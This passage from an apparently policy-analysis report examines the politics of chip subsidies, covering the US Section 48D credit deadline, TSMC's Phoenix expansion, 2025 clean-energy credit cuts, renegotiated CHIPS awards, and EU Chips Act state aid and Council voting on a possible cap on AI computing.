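Crapo and Wyden responded on August 5 with a joint statement supporting an extension. The Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* mentions investments "including in Idaho and Oregon", their home states. Their support matters more than most senators' because they lead the committee that would have to approve an extension. They did not give a date or say how long the credit should last.

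On November 19 Cornyn and Kelly introduced S. 5809, a bill to extend the credit's deadline by five years, and it went to the Finance Committee. Cornyn's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, had "Outcompete China" in its title. Two days later the Semiconductor Industry Association called on Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, and on November 24 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, asked for an extension to 2032. Gelsinger complained that hardly anyone was talking about the deadline, and argued that tariffs could not replace the credit because a tariff gives a company a reason to build but doesn't help it pay. Announced investment had by then passed $825 billion, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, a Korean news report on the campaign (박, 2026).

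The bill was still in committee in late November, about five weeks before the deadline. Congress could attach an extension to a year-end tax or spending bill, and it has often revived expired tax credits retroactively. But companies can't count on a retroactive renewal when they choose a site, so the country might lose some projects even if the lapse is short.

Home-state interest is far easier to see in this fight than in the House vote of 2022. Cornyn, Kelly, Crapo and Wyden come from Texas, Arizona, Idaho and Oregon, which together have 73% of the CHIPS award money. All four supported chip subsidies before any company had an award, so the awards did not create that support. Cornyn, Crapo and Wyden were writing subsidy bills in 2020 and 2021, and Kelly was campaigning for the money before the act passed. Their states already had chip industries, which helps explain both why the senators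 wanted the subsidies and why the money went to those states.

Senator Blackburn and Representative Ciscomani are better candidates for members whom the program won over. Ciscomani took office in 2023 and issued a statement supporting the act the next year. These are two cases, and neither member has yet had to choose between the program and their party. The people who have done most to preserve the act supported it before it had created any jobs, although Erten and colleagues call job creation arguably a key basis of its political viability.

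The lack of attention to the deadline also fits what Pierson wrote about tax breaks. The credit has survived without much public attention, which also means few voters would notice if it lapsed. Building sites in Phoenix would not close on January 1, because plants already under construction keep the credit. The factories that would lose it are ones that companies have not yet promised to any town.

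### Groundbreaking in Phoenix

On December 4, 2026, 27 days before the deadline, Trump went to north Phoenix to break ground on TSMC's fifth fab there. *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix* (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026) described the event as the start of the campus's fifth phase. Whether or not the deadline influenced the date, starting construction before the end of the year protects a plant's claim to the 35% credit. The fab will make 1.4-nanometer chips, a generation beyond the most advanced now in production.

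Kate Gallego, the Democratic mayor of Phoenix, also spoke at the ceremony and thanked the roughly 30,000 construction workers who had worked on the site. She had traveled to Taiwan in 2019 to recruit TSMC, when the project was worth $12 billion. She and the president could share a stage because both were praising the factory and nobody there had to defend the grant.

Trump announced that TSMC's investment in Arizona had grown from $265 billion to $365 billion. A company spokesperson later said it was still $265 billion, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). The extra $100 billion that Stimson attributed to the company that day therefore seems to have come from Trump. TSMC announced a $100 billion expansion in July, and Trump may have counted it twice. The disputed amount is about two and a half times the entire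 CHIPS incentives program. The White House repeated the $365 billion figure in a release the day after Trump's announcement.

The job figures are even further apart, partly because they don't all count the same thing.

| Source | Investment | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $265 billion | 6,000 at the first three fabs, about 12,000 at six |
| Fox Business, before the ceremony | $265 billion | 21,000 |
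| Trump, at the ceremony | $365 billion | 111,000 |
| White House, December 5 | $365 billion | More than 100,000, including 43,000 in construction |

TSMC's figures cover permanent employees and come from two local press reports, the one on the investment total and The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion as Trump, Gallego Tout Jobs* (2026). The 21,000 figure is for jobs that the expansion would support. *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) put the number of construction workers on the site at 12,000 to 15,000. Trump's figure of 111,000 appears to include construction and indirect employment.

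The White House number is the hardest to explain. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) quotes the release's promise of more than 100,000 direct jobs, which leaves at least 57,000 after construction. TSMC's figures work out to about 2,000 employees per fab. Even if each of the 12 fabs and packaging plants it plans in Arizona employed that many, the total would be 24,000. Politicians who warn that a policy endangers TSMC's Arizona jobs can now cite published figures ranging from 6,000 to 111,000.

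## When geographic spread failed to protect a program

The law that raised the Section 48D chip credit to 35% in July 2025 also ended or shortened most of the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. Those credits supported solar and wind farms, battery plants and electric cars in far more districts than the chip program reached. If geographic spread protected subsidies, the clean-energy credits should have been harder to cut than the chip credit.

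### Where the clean-energy money went

From July 2022 to December 2024, companies spent $289 billion on clean-energy factories, power plants and industrial sites. Of that, 77% went to districts that Republicans held in early 2025, although they held only about half of the seats. The spending figures come from *Clean Investment Monitor* (Bermel, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which tracked more than 21,000 projects. Companies had yet to spend another $524 billion on announced projects, and 77% of that was also in Republican districts. Some of this investment would have happened without the credits.

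The private investment was also much less concentrated than the CHIPS awards. North Carolina's 9th district received the most, 3.6% of the total, and the top 20 districts together received 37%. Arizona's 8th district alone has 32% of the CHIPS awards. Comparing private investment with public money is rough, but the gap is very large.

Many people in Washington expected this map to protect the credits. Neil Chatterjee, a former Republican energy regulator, wrote in August 2024 that repeal was "extremely unlikely", as Grist later reported. In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal, partly because of the money flowing to their districts.

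### The letters and the votes

Some of those members defended the credits. In the summer of 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Johnson not to repeal them. The following March, 21 House Republicans (2025) wrote to the chairman of the tax committee, warning that early phaseouts would raise power bills and endanger investments. They asked for changes to be "targeted and pragmatic", but didn't say which credits they would insist on, or threaten to vote against a bill that cut them.

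House Republicans from the districts where companies had invested the most in clean energy were more likely to sign the March letter, but most did not sign, even though the letter was mild. Republicans held 17 of the top 20 districts, and four of those 17 members (24%) signed, compared with about 8% of other House Republicans. Many of the remaining signers held competitive seats.

The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. A single signer could have defeated it by switching sides, but 20 of the 21 signers voted yes. The other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to vote yes, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Buddy Carter of Georgia, who had signed the letter and whose district had seven projects with 4,462 jobs, called the bill "once-in-a-generation".

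In June, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to soften the cuts. The Senate passed its version only because Vice President Vance broke a tie, so one more Republican no vote would have stopped it there too. When the bill returned to the House, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was the only one of the 13 to vote no, pv magazine reported.

The letters may have had some effect. The first House version required wind and solar projects to break ground within 60 days of the law's enactment and deliver power by the end of 2028. The final law gave developers a year to start construction and set a deadline for producing power only for projects that start later. Senators had their own reasons to want more time, so it is hard to know how much the letters helped.

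According to Grist, the signers traded the credits for something they wanted more. Moderates from New York and other high-tax states sought a larger deduction for state and local taxes, and the House bill raised the limit from $10,000 to $40,000. The same kind of trade lets a few host districts win a subsidy. Members vote on a whole package, so party leaders can compensate a subsidy's defenders with something else.

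Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, one of the few members the CHIPS Act may have won over, had to choose between clean-energy subsidies and his party. He signed both the March and June letters, then voted for the bill. Dan Newhouse of Washington cited the Democrats' climate deal in 2022 as a reason to oppose the CHIPS Act. In 2025 he signed a letter to protect credits that came from that deal, then voted to cut them two months later. Clean-energy investment probably made some Republicans friendlier to the subsidies, as theories of policy feedback predict, but it didn't change how they voted.

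Almost every Republican voted the same way here, so a statistical study of the vote would have little variation to explain. A House vote on solar tariffs split members less neatly by party, but CSIS found that partisanship still drove most of the voting.

### Voters who changed their minds

Research on public opinion supports the theory more. The Inflation Reduction Act gave larger credits to projects in "energy communities", areas with many fossil-fuel jobs and an unemployment rate at or above the national average. In *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, Balkir (2026) compared these counties with others that had many fossil-fuel jobs but below-average unemployment. The larger credits led to 33% more renewable capacity, or 11% more after excluding projects that companies had already planned.

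Balkir then used a large annual survey to see whether residents' views had changed. Support for state rules requiring a minimum share of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points more in the energy communities than in the comparison counties. Among Republicans weakly attached to the party, it rose by 10.5 points, from about 50%. Support for limits on carbon emissions did not rise in the same way, so residents had not become more supportive of environmental policy in general.

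These results are relevant to the last step in the argument about fabs. Rules that require renewable energy increase demand for what the local projects produce, so investment seems to have made people more supportive of a policy that also helps the projects' customers. But the two groups of counties differed in unemployment, and their opinions might have diverged for reasons other than investment.

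Clean-energy investment still did not consistently win votes. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* describes research in which voters gave governors more credit than President Biden for local clean-energy projects. The weakly attached Republicans Balkir identified have little influence in safe seats, where primaries matter most.

### What Congress cut and what it kept

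The law treated the clean-energy credits very differently from one another. These estimates cover 2025 to 2034 and come from the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which calculates the cost of tax bills for Congress.

| Credits for | Main change in July 2025 | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended in September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
| New clean power plants | Early deadlines for wind and solar | Saves $191 billion |
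| Home energy improvements, such as solar panels | Ended in December 2025 | Saves $99 billion |
| Making clean-energy parts | Faster phaseout for some products | Saves $50 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | New limits on foreign ties | About zero |
| Capturing carbon | Higher payments for some uses | Costs $14 billion |
| Clean fuels | Extended | Costs $26 billion |
| Chip factories (Section 48D) | Raised from 25% to 35% | Costs $15 billion |

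Congress kept part of the subsidy for battery factories but ended the credits for buying electric cars. The credit for making batteries and other clean-energy parts will cost about half as much as before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), although the report compared estimates made two years apart with different methods.

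This is the closest American parallel to what might happen to chips if Congress limited AI computing but kept supporting fabs. A legal cap would be harsher than ending a purchase subsidy, and chipmakers might fight it harder. But the battery plants' local supporters did not save the credits for the plants' customers, even with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in Republican districts.

### Why chips fared better

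Republicans seem to have objected to particular technologies in the Inflation Reduction Act more than to the law's Democratic origin. Its nuclear, carbon-capture and clean-fuel credits survived or grew under the 2025 law. Party may also have mattered, since no Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, while 41 voted for the CHIPS Act. The 2025 law placed most of its clean-energy cuts under the heading "Termination of Green New Deal Subsidies" and the larger chip credit in a chapter on "American Job Creators".

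The security argument is less specific to chips than it seems. Brugger (2025) reported in *Tech giants want their say in megabill tax credit fight* that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, asked the Senate to soften the energy cuts because data centers needed power to compete with China in AI. Republicans who represented the areas around the two Ford battery plants used China's dominance of the supply chain as an argument against electric vehicles. Chips had an advantage because Trump's own cabinet had made the security case for them in 2020.

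Republicans also needed money to pay for tax cuts. The law's energy provisions save a net $499 billion, about 33 times the cost of the increase in the chip credit. Ending the chip credit would have raised much less. The need for money explains why Congress cut clean-energy subsidies, but not why it increased the chip credit or passed the clean-fuel extension, which costs more than the chip increase.

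Olson's theory suggests a few large chipmakers should defend a subsidy better than thousands of clean-energy firms. The Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits for industries with different interests, which let House leaders deal with them one at a time. After a draft of the bill preserved the biofuel credits, only 14 of the 21 signers joined a new statement defending clean-energy credits. A few large companies also dominate carmaking, but the credits for their customers were among the first to end, so the number of firms can't be the whole explanation.

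Clean energy also had organized opponents within the majority party, who had less at stake locally than its defenders but cared more about winning. In May 2025, 38 House Republicans signed a letter demanding full repeal. Only ten of them had projects under the law in their districts, Inside Climate News reported, and 28 came from districts that leaned Republican by at least ten points. Having no local projects may have made it easier for these members to attack the credits, though Ralph Norman of South Carolina signed despite having six projects and 1,933 promised jobs at home.

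No similar group demanded an end to Section 48D. Chips and clean energy differ in all five respects, so one comparison can't fully separate the explanations. Opposition within the majority party fits the details best, because it also helps explain which clean-energy credits survived. Geographic spread may help keep a subsidy that the majority party mildly dislikes, but this case suggests it can't save one the party has promised to end.

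### A 4% rule for fab awards

Congress has to vote to change a tax credit, but the Commerce Department can renegotiate a CHIPS award by itself. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate panel that the department was renegotiating awards and that some earlier deals "should have never been done", according to Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025). Lutnick wanted awards to be worth 4% or less of a project's value and called 10% "overly generous", Construction Dive reported. The median award was 14.2%, so very few projects met the 4% standard.

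A company can meet it by giving up money or by promising to invest more. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of its original $65 billion plan. After TSMC added $100 billion to the plan, the same grant was 4%:

6.6 / 65 = 10.2%  
6.6 / (65 + 100) = 4.0%

Micron also raised its planned investment, and Commerce then gave it another $275 million. Samsung has an award worth 12.8% of a $37 billion project. To bring that share down to 4%, it would have to give up about $3.3 billion or raise its investment to about $119 billion. By July 2026, Samsung had announced neither, and the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cut.

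On paper, host districts have lost nothing under the 4% rule. The rule mostly encouraged the largest companies to announce larger plans, which a small supplier can't do. If Commerce applies it to future awards, it will work against the small projects that bring more states into the program.

Commerce had amended awards for 14 companies by April 2026, according to GAO. Many changes were minor, such as removing a requirement to provide childcare. One company postponed two projects by two years to add a third at a different location, where it expected to start production sooner. Politicians in one place may therefore have to wait while another place gets a plant.

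### Intel's money comes loose from its plants

Commerce changed Intel's award much more. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, a 9.9% stake, at about $20.50 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS award and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, the military chip program. Intel (2025) reported that it received the full $5.7 billion on August 27, five days after signing the agreement.

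In return for the shares, Commerce also removed every milestone that Intel had not yet reached. Intel's six projects now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion, the amount of the original award, on eligible costs. Intel could apparently meet that condition without opening its planned fab in New Albany, Ohio, whose representative had voted for the CHIPS Act. Construction there was continuing in June 2026, but the award no longer gives the government much leverage to make Intel finish.

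The new agreement, which Congress did not vote on, protects the company's structure instead. If Intel's share of its own manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government can buy about 5% more of Intel at $20 a share. That discourages Intel from selling its fabs, but it doesn't guarantee any town a plant.

### Research money and new recipients

The research side of the program lost much more. In 2022 Congress provided $11 billion for chip research and required Commerce to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Biden administration chose a nonprofit called Natcast to run it, with facilities planned in New York, California and Arizona. Commerce canceled Natcast's funding in 2025, arguing that the Biden administration had set up the nonprofit illegally.

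GAO found that Commerce had canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion, or 71% of the research money. In August 2026 the department still had no detailed plan for reestablishing the center, even though the law requires one. It had also canceled or paused awards for packaging research.

New York and Arizona have two of the three largest shares of the fab money, and their senators support the CHIPS Act, but this did not save Natcast. A research center employs far fewer people than a fab and has no single large company behind it, so Natcast's cancellation is weaker evidence against the idea that local defenders protect a program than the cancellation of a fab award would be. But it shows that a program can lose most of one part of its budget without Congress changing the law.

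Some of the money has gone to minerals and magnet companies. USA Rare Earth received a $277 million grant and a $1.3 billion loan for mines, metal plants and magnet factories. It gave the government shares equal in value to the grant, plus the right to buy more. Two other minerals and magnet projects also involved equity. Commerce had not considered equity when it set the size of earlier awards.

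In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million. Most of the money is for AI hardware, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to develop equipment that moves data with light and $245 million for a new type of AI memory from Kepler. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes this as a shift from subsidizing fabs to addressing the main bottlenecks in AI computing. In October the department signed four more letters, for up to $389 million. Two fusion energy companies, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, would get about two-thirds of that, based on figures in Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards to 4 firms* (2026).

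These changes give the coalition's members conflicting interests. A fusion company has little reason to oppose a cap on AI computing, while a company developing AI memory could lose most of its market. The AI companies may be more willing to fight for chip demand than the recipients they replaced, but there are only a few of them, and most have no large factory in any legislator's district.

### Two New York fabs with Japanese money

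GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in the company. By October 2026 it had agreed to give Commerce about 4%. That month, it also announced that it would operate two new fabs in Malta, New York, with up to $21 billion from Japan under the US–Japan trade agreement, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to operate two Japan-funded fabs in New York* (2026). The full $21 billion would be about 13 times the company's original CHIPS award and more than half of the $39 billion incentives program.

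The company plans to break ground on the first fab before the end of 2026, in time for the Section 48D deadline, and to start production in 2029. Each fab would process about 900,000 wafers a year, mainly for cars, industrial equipment and communications. Together they would create just over 1,000 manufacturing jobs. A limit on AI computing would do these fabs little direct harm, because most of their customers are in other industries.

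Commerce agreed to let GlobalFoundries shift up to $955 million, about 60% of its CHIPS award, toward technologies increasingly important to data centers. The money will go to sites in Malta and in Burlington, Vermont. Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment* reported that the total award stayed the same, but the company promised to raise its investment at those sites to $5 billion. The change gives a company that had little to do with AI processors a stake in the growth of AI.

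The trade agreement lets the president choose which projects receive Japanese money, so a New York representative who wants another fab has a reason to ask the White House before asking a congressional committee. In this case, a president secured much more money for one town than it was originally awarded, without members of Congress trading votes.

### Who has the bargaining power

The fab-subsidy coalition can block legislation, but that is of limited use against these changes. Commerce didn't need a vote in Congress to convert Intel's grant into shares, cancel Natcast's funding or take a stake in GlobalFoundries. To stop those decisions, members would have had to pass a new law, probably over the president's veto.

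The way Commerce pays companies adds to the president's advantage. In April 2026 it still owed them about $18 billion in grants. A company that misses a deadline has to ask the department for an extension, and its representative in Congress may have to ask too. Criticizing the president while that request is pending could put the local plant at risk. There is no public record of Commerce withholding a payment for this reason, but companies and legislators can see that it might.

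Contracts still limit what a president can do, and Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a future administration could undo its equity deal. Commerce had committed 89% of the available incentives by July 2026, so it has little left to offer new applicants unless Congress provides more. Companies have a good reason to prefer the Section 48D credit because it doesn't depend on Commerce.

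The coalition is probably strongest when it defends a tax credit in Congress and weakest when it needs a favor from the Commerce Department. A president who opposed a cap on AI computing could use chipmakers' dependence on the department to enlist them and their local allies against the cap. The same dependence would also help a president who wanted a cap, because a company still waiting for its grant would have reason to hesitate before opposing the president.

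## The EU Chips Act and competition among member states

European subsidies for fabs come from national budgets, so German taxpayers provide almost all the public money for a fab in Dresden, whereas taxpayers in every American state help pay for one in Phoenix. The German government therefore needs permission from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to subsidize a plant, but it doesn't need votes from other member states.

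### Where the €43 billion was to come from

The European Chips Act has three pillars. The first funds research and shared facilities, the second covers subsidies for production plants, and the third deals with monitoring and shortages. When the Commission presented the plan in February 2022, it announced at least €43 billion in investment by 2030 and expected private companies to add about the same amount.

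The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025) broke the €43 billion down by source.

| Expected source | Amount |
|---|---|
| National governments, for new production plants | €21.9 billion |
| National governments, for joint industrial projects | €8.1 billion |
| National governments, for research and other shared costs | €5.3 billion |
| EU programs that the Commission manages directly | €4.5 billion |
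| Other EU funds | €1.4 billion |
| Equity investment that EU funds were meant to attract | €2.1 billion |

National governments were to provide about 82% of the total funding. The Commission managed about a tenth, and most of that came from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, two general programs for research and technology. The act therefore brought little new EU money. The Commission also has no mandate to coordinate what governments spend on plants.

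### The first-of-a-kind test

EU treaties generally forbid state aid that distorts competition, partly to stop rich countries from outbidding poorer ones for factories. The Chips Act package explains how the Commission applies one of the exceptions to chip plants. To qualify, a plant must be "first-of-a-kind", which the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) defines as a new or substantially upgraded plant with an innovation that nobody has yet built, or committed to build, in the EU.

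The innovation can be a larger wafer rather than a smaller process node. Infineon makes power chips from gallium nitride on 200-millimeter wafers in Villach, Austria. In October 2026 the Commission approved aid for moving to 300-millimeter wafers because no plant in the EU makes these chips at that size, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenlights €319m Austrian aid for trailblazing semiconductor upgrade* (2026).

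A government picks a project and notifies the Commission. Officials then check whether the plant is new in kind, whether the company would have built it in Europe anyway, and whether the aid is larger than the funding gap. This gap is the amount by which a plant's expected costs exceed its expected revenue over its lifetime, with future sums discounted to today's value:

maximum aid = present value of costs − present value of revenue

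If a plant costs €10 billion on this measure and is expected to earn €6 billion, the government may pay up to €4 billion. If a policy lowered expected chip sales to €5 billion, the limit would rise to €5 billion. The European rules therefore let governments make up for weak demand with more public money, until the plant is no longer worth building.

The European Commission's *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities* lists the conditions companies accept in return for aid: taking priority orders during a shortage, training workers, and giving Germany a share of any unexpected profits. The federal government and the states where the plants are located split the cost of all four grants.

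The first-of-a-kind test also gives governments a reason to hurry, because once one country has a commitment for a certain kind of plant, a similar plant elsewhere may no longer qualify. Companies may start building before the Commission decides, which saves time, but the auditors warned that this favors projects whose owners would take the risk without aid.

### Half of the approved aid is German

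By November 16, 2026, the Commission had approved aid for first-of-a-kind plants in 21 decisions. The running total in The Brussels Times' *EU greenlights €57.6m German aid to boost chip manufacturing race* (2026) comes to about €15.3 billion with the two latest grants. The last row below is that total minus the known approvals.

| Country | Main approvals | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Dresden: ESMC €5 billion, Infineon €920 million, GlobalFoundries €495 million; ten smaller grants | €7.6 billion | 50% |
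| Italy | Catania: STMicroelectronics €2 billion and €293 million; Novara: Silicon Box €1.3 billion | €3.6 billion | 24% |
| France | Crolles: STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries €2.9 billion | €2.9 billion | 19% |
| Austria | Villach: Infineon €319 million; Premstätten: ams Osram €227 million | €0.5 billion | 4% |
| Czechia | Rožnov: onsemi €450 million | €0.5 billion | 3% |
| Remainder | One decision | About €0.2 billion | 1% |

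Germany has 50% of the aid (7.6 / 15.3) but only 19% of the EU's population. Dresden alone has 42%, close to Arizona's 44% of the CHIPS awards. The largest grant is for ESMC, a joint venture of TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which expects to process 480,000 wafers a year by 2029, according to Design & Reuse. At least 21 of the 27 member states have no approved plant. The effective number of countries receiving aid is 2.9, compared with 4.0 for American states, calculated the same way.

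European grants cover much more of a plant's cost than CHIPS awards do. The European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* puts total public and private investment at over €33 billion. Aid pays for a little under half of that. The Section 48D credit brings total American support close to the same share.

The auditors expected aid to become more concentrated in large member states because the act relies heavily on national money. Countries also compete through taxes, and the Commission has little information about this. None of the known approvals is for a plant in the Netherlands, but the country gave two chip companies €3.1 billion in corporate tax reductions between 2018 and 2022.

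### What reaches the other countries

Governments spread money more widely through Important Projects of Common European Interest, in which companies from several countries work on related research and early production. The Commission approved the second such project for microelectronics in 2023. It covers 56 companies in 14 member states, with €8.1 billion in aid. The first, in 2018, involved four current member states and the United Kingdom.

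The pilot lines, where companies can test new technologies before mass production, are also in several countries. Research institutes in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain lead the five lines, and each works with partners elsewhere. The EU planned to contribute about €1.9 billion, with national governments matching that amount.

Almost every member state gets a competence center, which helps small companies and universities use the pilot lines and design tools. In November 2024 the EU's chip partnership selected 29 centers for 25 participating countries. The EU budgeted €136 million for the network over four years, or less than €5 million per center. ESMC's grant is about a thousand times that. As in the United States, the smallest grants are spread across the most places. A minister can publicize the opening of a center with a few engineers and a training budget, but the center probably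 doesn't give the country much reason to care about chip sales.

### Magdeburg and Wrocław

Germany's share would have been much larger if Intel had built its planned fabs in Magdeburg, the capital of Saxony-Anhalt. In June 2023 the federal government promised €9.9 billion toward the two fabs, which were expected to cost more than €30 billion. Intel also planned a packaging and testing plant near Wrocław, Poland, for which the Polish government had offered about €1.7 billion. The company put both projects on hold in September 2024 and canceled them in July 2025. Its chief executive said Intel had invested too much, too early, without enough demand.

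German politicians responded to the delay by arguing over the subsidy, which had been promised to one company at one site and had few defenders once the company no longer wanted it. Finance Minister Christian Lindner wanted to use the money to close a gap in the federal budget, while Economy Minister Robert Habeck wanted to keep it for other investments. Saxony-Anhalt and Poland looked for other investors for their sites.

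Two months after Intel's announcement, the German government invited proposals for smaller chip projects. Since December 2025 the Commission has approved 11 German grants totaling €1.7 billion, for sites in eight of the country's 16 states. The largest is €495 million for GlobalFoundries in Dresden (Global Trade Alert, 2025). Saxony-Anhalt's only grant is €66 million for a materials plant in Bitterfeld, less than 1% of what Intel was to receive in Magdeburg.

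German subsidies now reach more places for much less money, as they would if the government were trying to build a broad domestic coalition. This spread may be accidental, since no other company wanted to build a plant on Intel's scale in Germany. Most of the new recipients make power chips, materials or equipment, often for carmakers and other industrial companies.

### The 20% target

The EU aimed to make 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips, by value, by 2030. In 2025, the Court of Auditors concluded that the Chips Act was very unlikely to be enough to meet this target. The Commission forecast a share of 11.7%. Reaching 20% would have required roughly four times the existing production capacity, and a plant approved in 2025 might not start production until 2030.

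The auditors also found that the target's starting point did not match what the target measured. The Commission had assumed that the EU already had 10%, but that figure was EU-based companies' share of revenue across the whole chip industry. In 2020 the only two companies making 5-nanometer chips were in Taiwan and South Korea, and the auditors found no production in the EU below 22 nanometers. Only two of the 13 plants that might have qualified as first-of-a-kind would have made chips below 5 nanometers. The company planning both had put them on hold, so it was apparently Intel.

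European buyers wanted few of these chips. In a 2022 survey of 43 companies, most of the expected demand was for chips of 65 to 90 nanometers. The auditors couldn't tell whether the act gave enough weight to these needs because the Commission had skipped a full impact assessment, citing the urgency of the shortage.

*The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a review for the European Parliament's research service, cites a later projection that EU capacity will grow by 38% by 2030. Global capacity should grow about as fast, which would leave the EU's share of capacity at around 8%. The auditors' 11.7% is a share of revenue, so the two figures don't conflict.

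### A second act about demand

In March 2025 the Netherlands and eight other countries launched the Semicon Coalition to press for a new law. By September all 27 member states had joined. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Declaration of the Semicon Coalition* (2025) called the 20% target unrealistic and too broad. The governments wanted faster approval of joint projects, easier permits, a skills program, and an EU budget from 2028 that reflected the importance of chips. They also wanted to develop a European supply chain for AI chips.

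The declaration didn't specify an amount of money or a site for a plant. In Weingast's model, legislators agree to include everyone because each expects a project, but these governments could agree because nobody had yet divided up any money or plants. Their agreement is good evidence that chips are popular with governments, but not that all 27 would make sacrifices for them. The declaration also contained no mention of export controls or request for protection against limits on chip sales.

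The Commission proposed the successor law, Chips Act 2.0, on June 3, 2026. It was still a proposal in late October, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, must both agree to it.

The new law would do much more to raise demand. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) warns that new plants could stand partly idle without reliable customers. It would use public purchasing to create early orders for European chips, and let authorities consider security of supply as well as price. It also relies on a separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to expand data centers and so increase demand for AI chips. The highest priority would be a plant for leading-edge chips, including AI chips, which could begin pilot production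 between 2030 and 2033.

This plan is the clearest case so far of a government treating fab subsidies and chip demand as one policy. A cap on AI computing would work directly against it. But much of the plan aims to persuade European buyers to choose European chips, which could continue under a cap. For now, the EU imports almost all of its most advanced chips, so new AI data centers would mainly create orders for fabs in Asia and the United States. The industrial case for more demand is also poorly documented. Lotito notes that the survey of industrial chip users behind the Commission's evaluation received only seven responses.

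Most objections are about money and control. *May EU Policy Brief* (2026), from SEMI Europe, the European arm of the chip suppliers' association, noted that a leaked draft had no dedicated budget and would force companies to share information. The published version would exempt companies from some information requests if they joined a data-sharing platform. Technology Industries of Finland, a business group, liked the framework but said its success would depend on where the money goes and who decides, according to Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026). Chipmakers and suppliers have complained for years about slow approvals and a first-of-a-kind test that left out chip design and many materials. The new law would widen the test and speed up permits. No member state seems to oppose subsidizing chips as such, but the harder argument, over the EU budget from 2028, is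 unresolved.

### Who could block a limit on chip demand

An EU-wide cap on AI computing would probably follow the same procedure as Chips Act 2.0. The Commission would have to propose it first, which is unlikely while it is trying to build more data centers. In the Council, the law would need at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents could block it with four governments representing more than 35% of the population, or with 13 governments of any size. An abstention counts as a no vote, so a coalition government that can't agree on a position helps the opponents.

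Germany has about 83.6 million people, France 68.6 million, Italy 58.9 million and the Netherlands 18.0 million, out of 450.4 million in the EU at the start of 2025:

(83.6 + 68.6 + 58.9 + 18.0) / 450.4 = 50.9%

These four countries could block the law easily. Other combinations show how much depends on Germany.

| Governments voting no or abstaining | Share of EU population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
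| Germany, France, Italy, Netherlands | 50.9% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.9% | No, they need a fourth government |
| Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Malta | 35.8% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Netherlands, Austria | 34.3% | No |
| Germany, Italy, France, Austria, Czechia | 51.3% | Yes |

The five countries with known fab aid, shown in the last row, could together block a law in the Council, while the places with CHIPS awards are in at most 6% of US House districts. Geographic concentration matters less in the Council because a government votes with the weight of its whole population, even if all its fabs are in one city. But that government also answers to people who live far from a fab, so supporters of Dresden's fabs must first persuade the German government.

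If the EU chose a tax on computing instead of a cap, the Council would normally have to approve it unanimously, so any single government could block it.

The four large chip countries are much less certain to use their votes this way. ESMC's plant will mostly serve carmakers and industrial companies, and the Catania plants make power chips, so a cap would do little harm to either. Germany has a more direct stake in Oberkochen, where Zeiss makes optics for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print leading-edge chips. The European Commission's *Commission approves €288 million German State aid for first-of-a-kind facilities* includes €222 million for Zeiss, about 3% of Germany's approved aid. Governments might still oppose a cap, but to protect their AI companies rather than because of fab subsidies.

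### What the Dutch did about ASML

The Dutch government has had to choose several times between security policy and the sales of ASML, a chip equipment maker near Eindhoven that is one of the country's most valuable companies. Under American pressure, it has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. In March 2023 it announced that ASML would need a license to export the more advanced of its deep-ultraviolet machines, which are older than the extreme-ultraviolet type but still widely used by chipmakers. It extended the requirement to more models in September 2024 and to some measuring equipment in April 2025.

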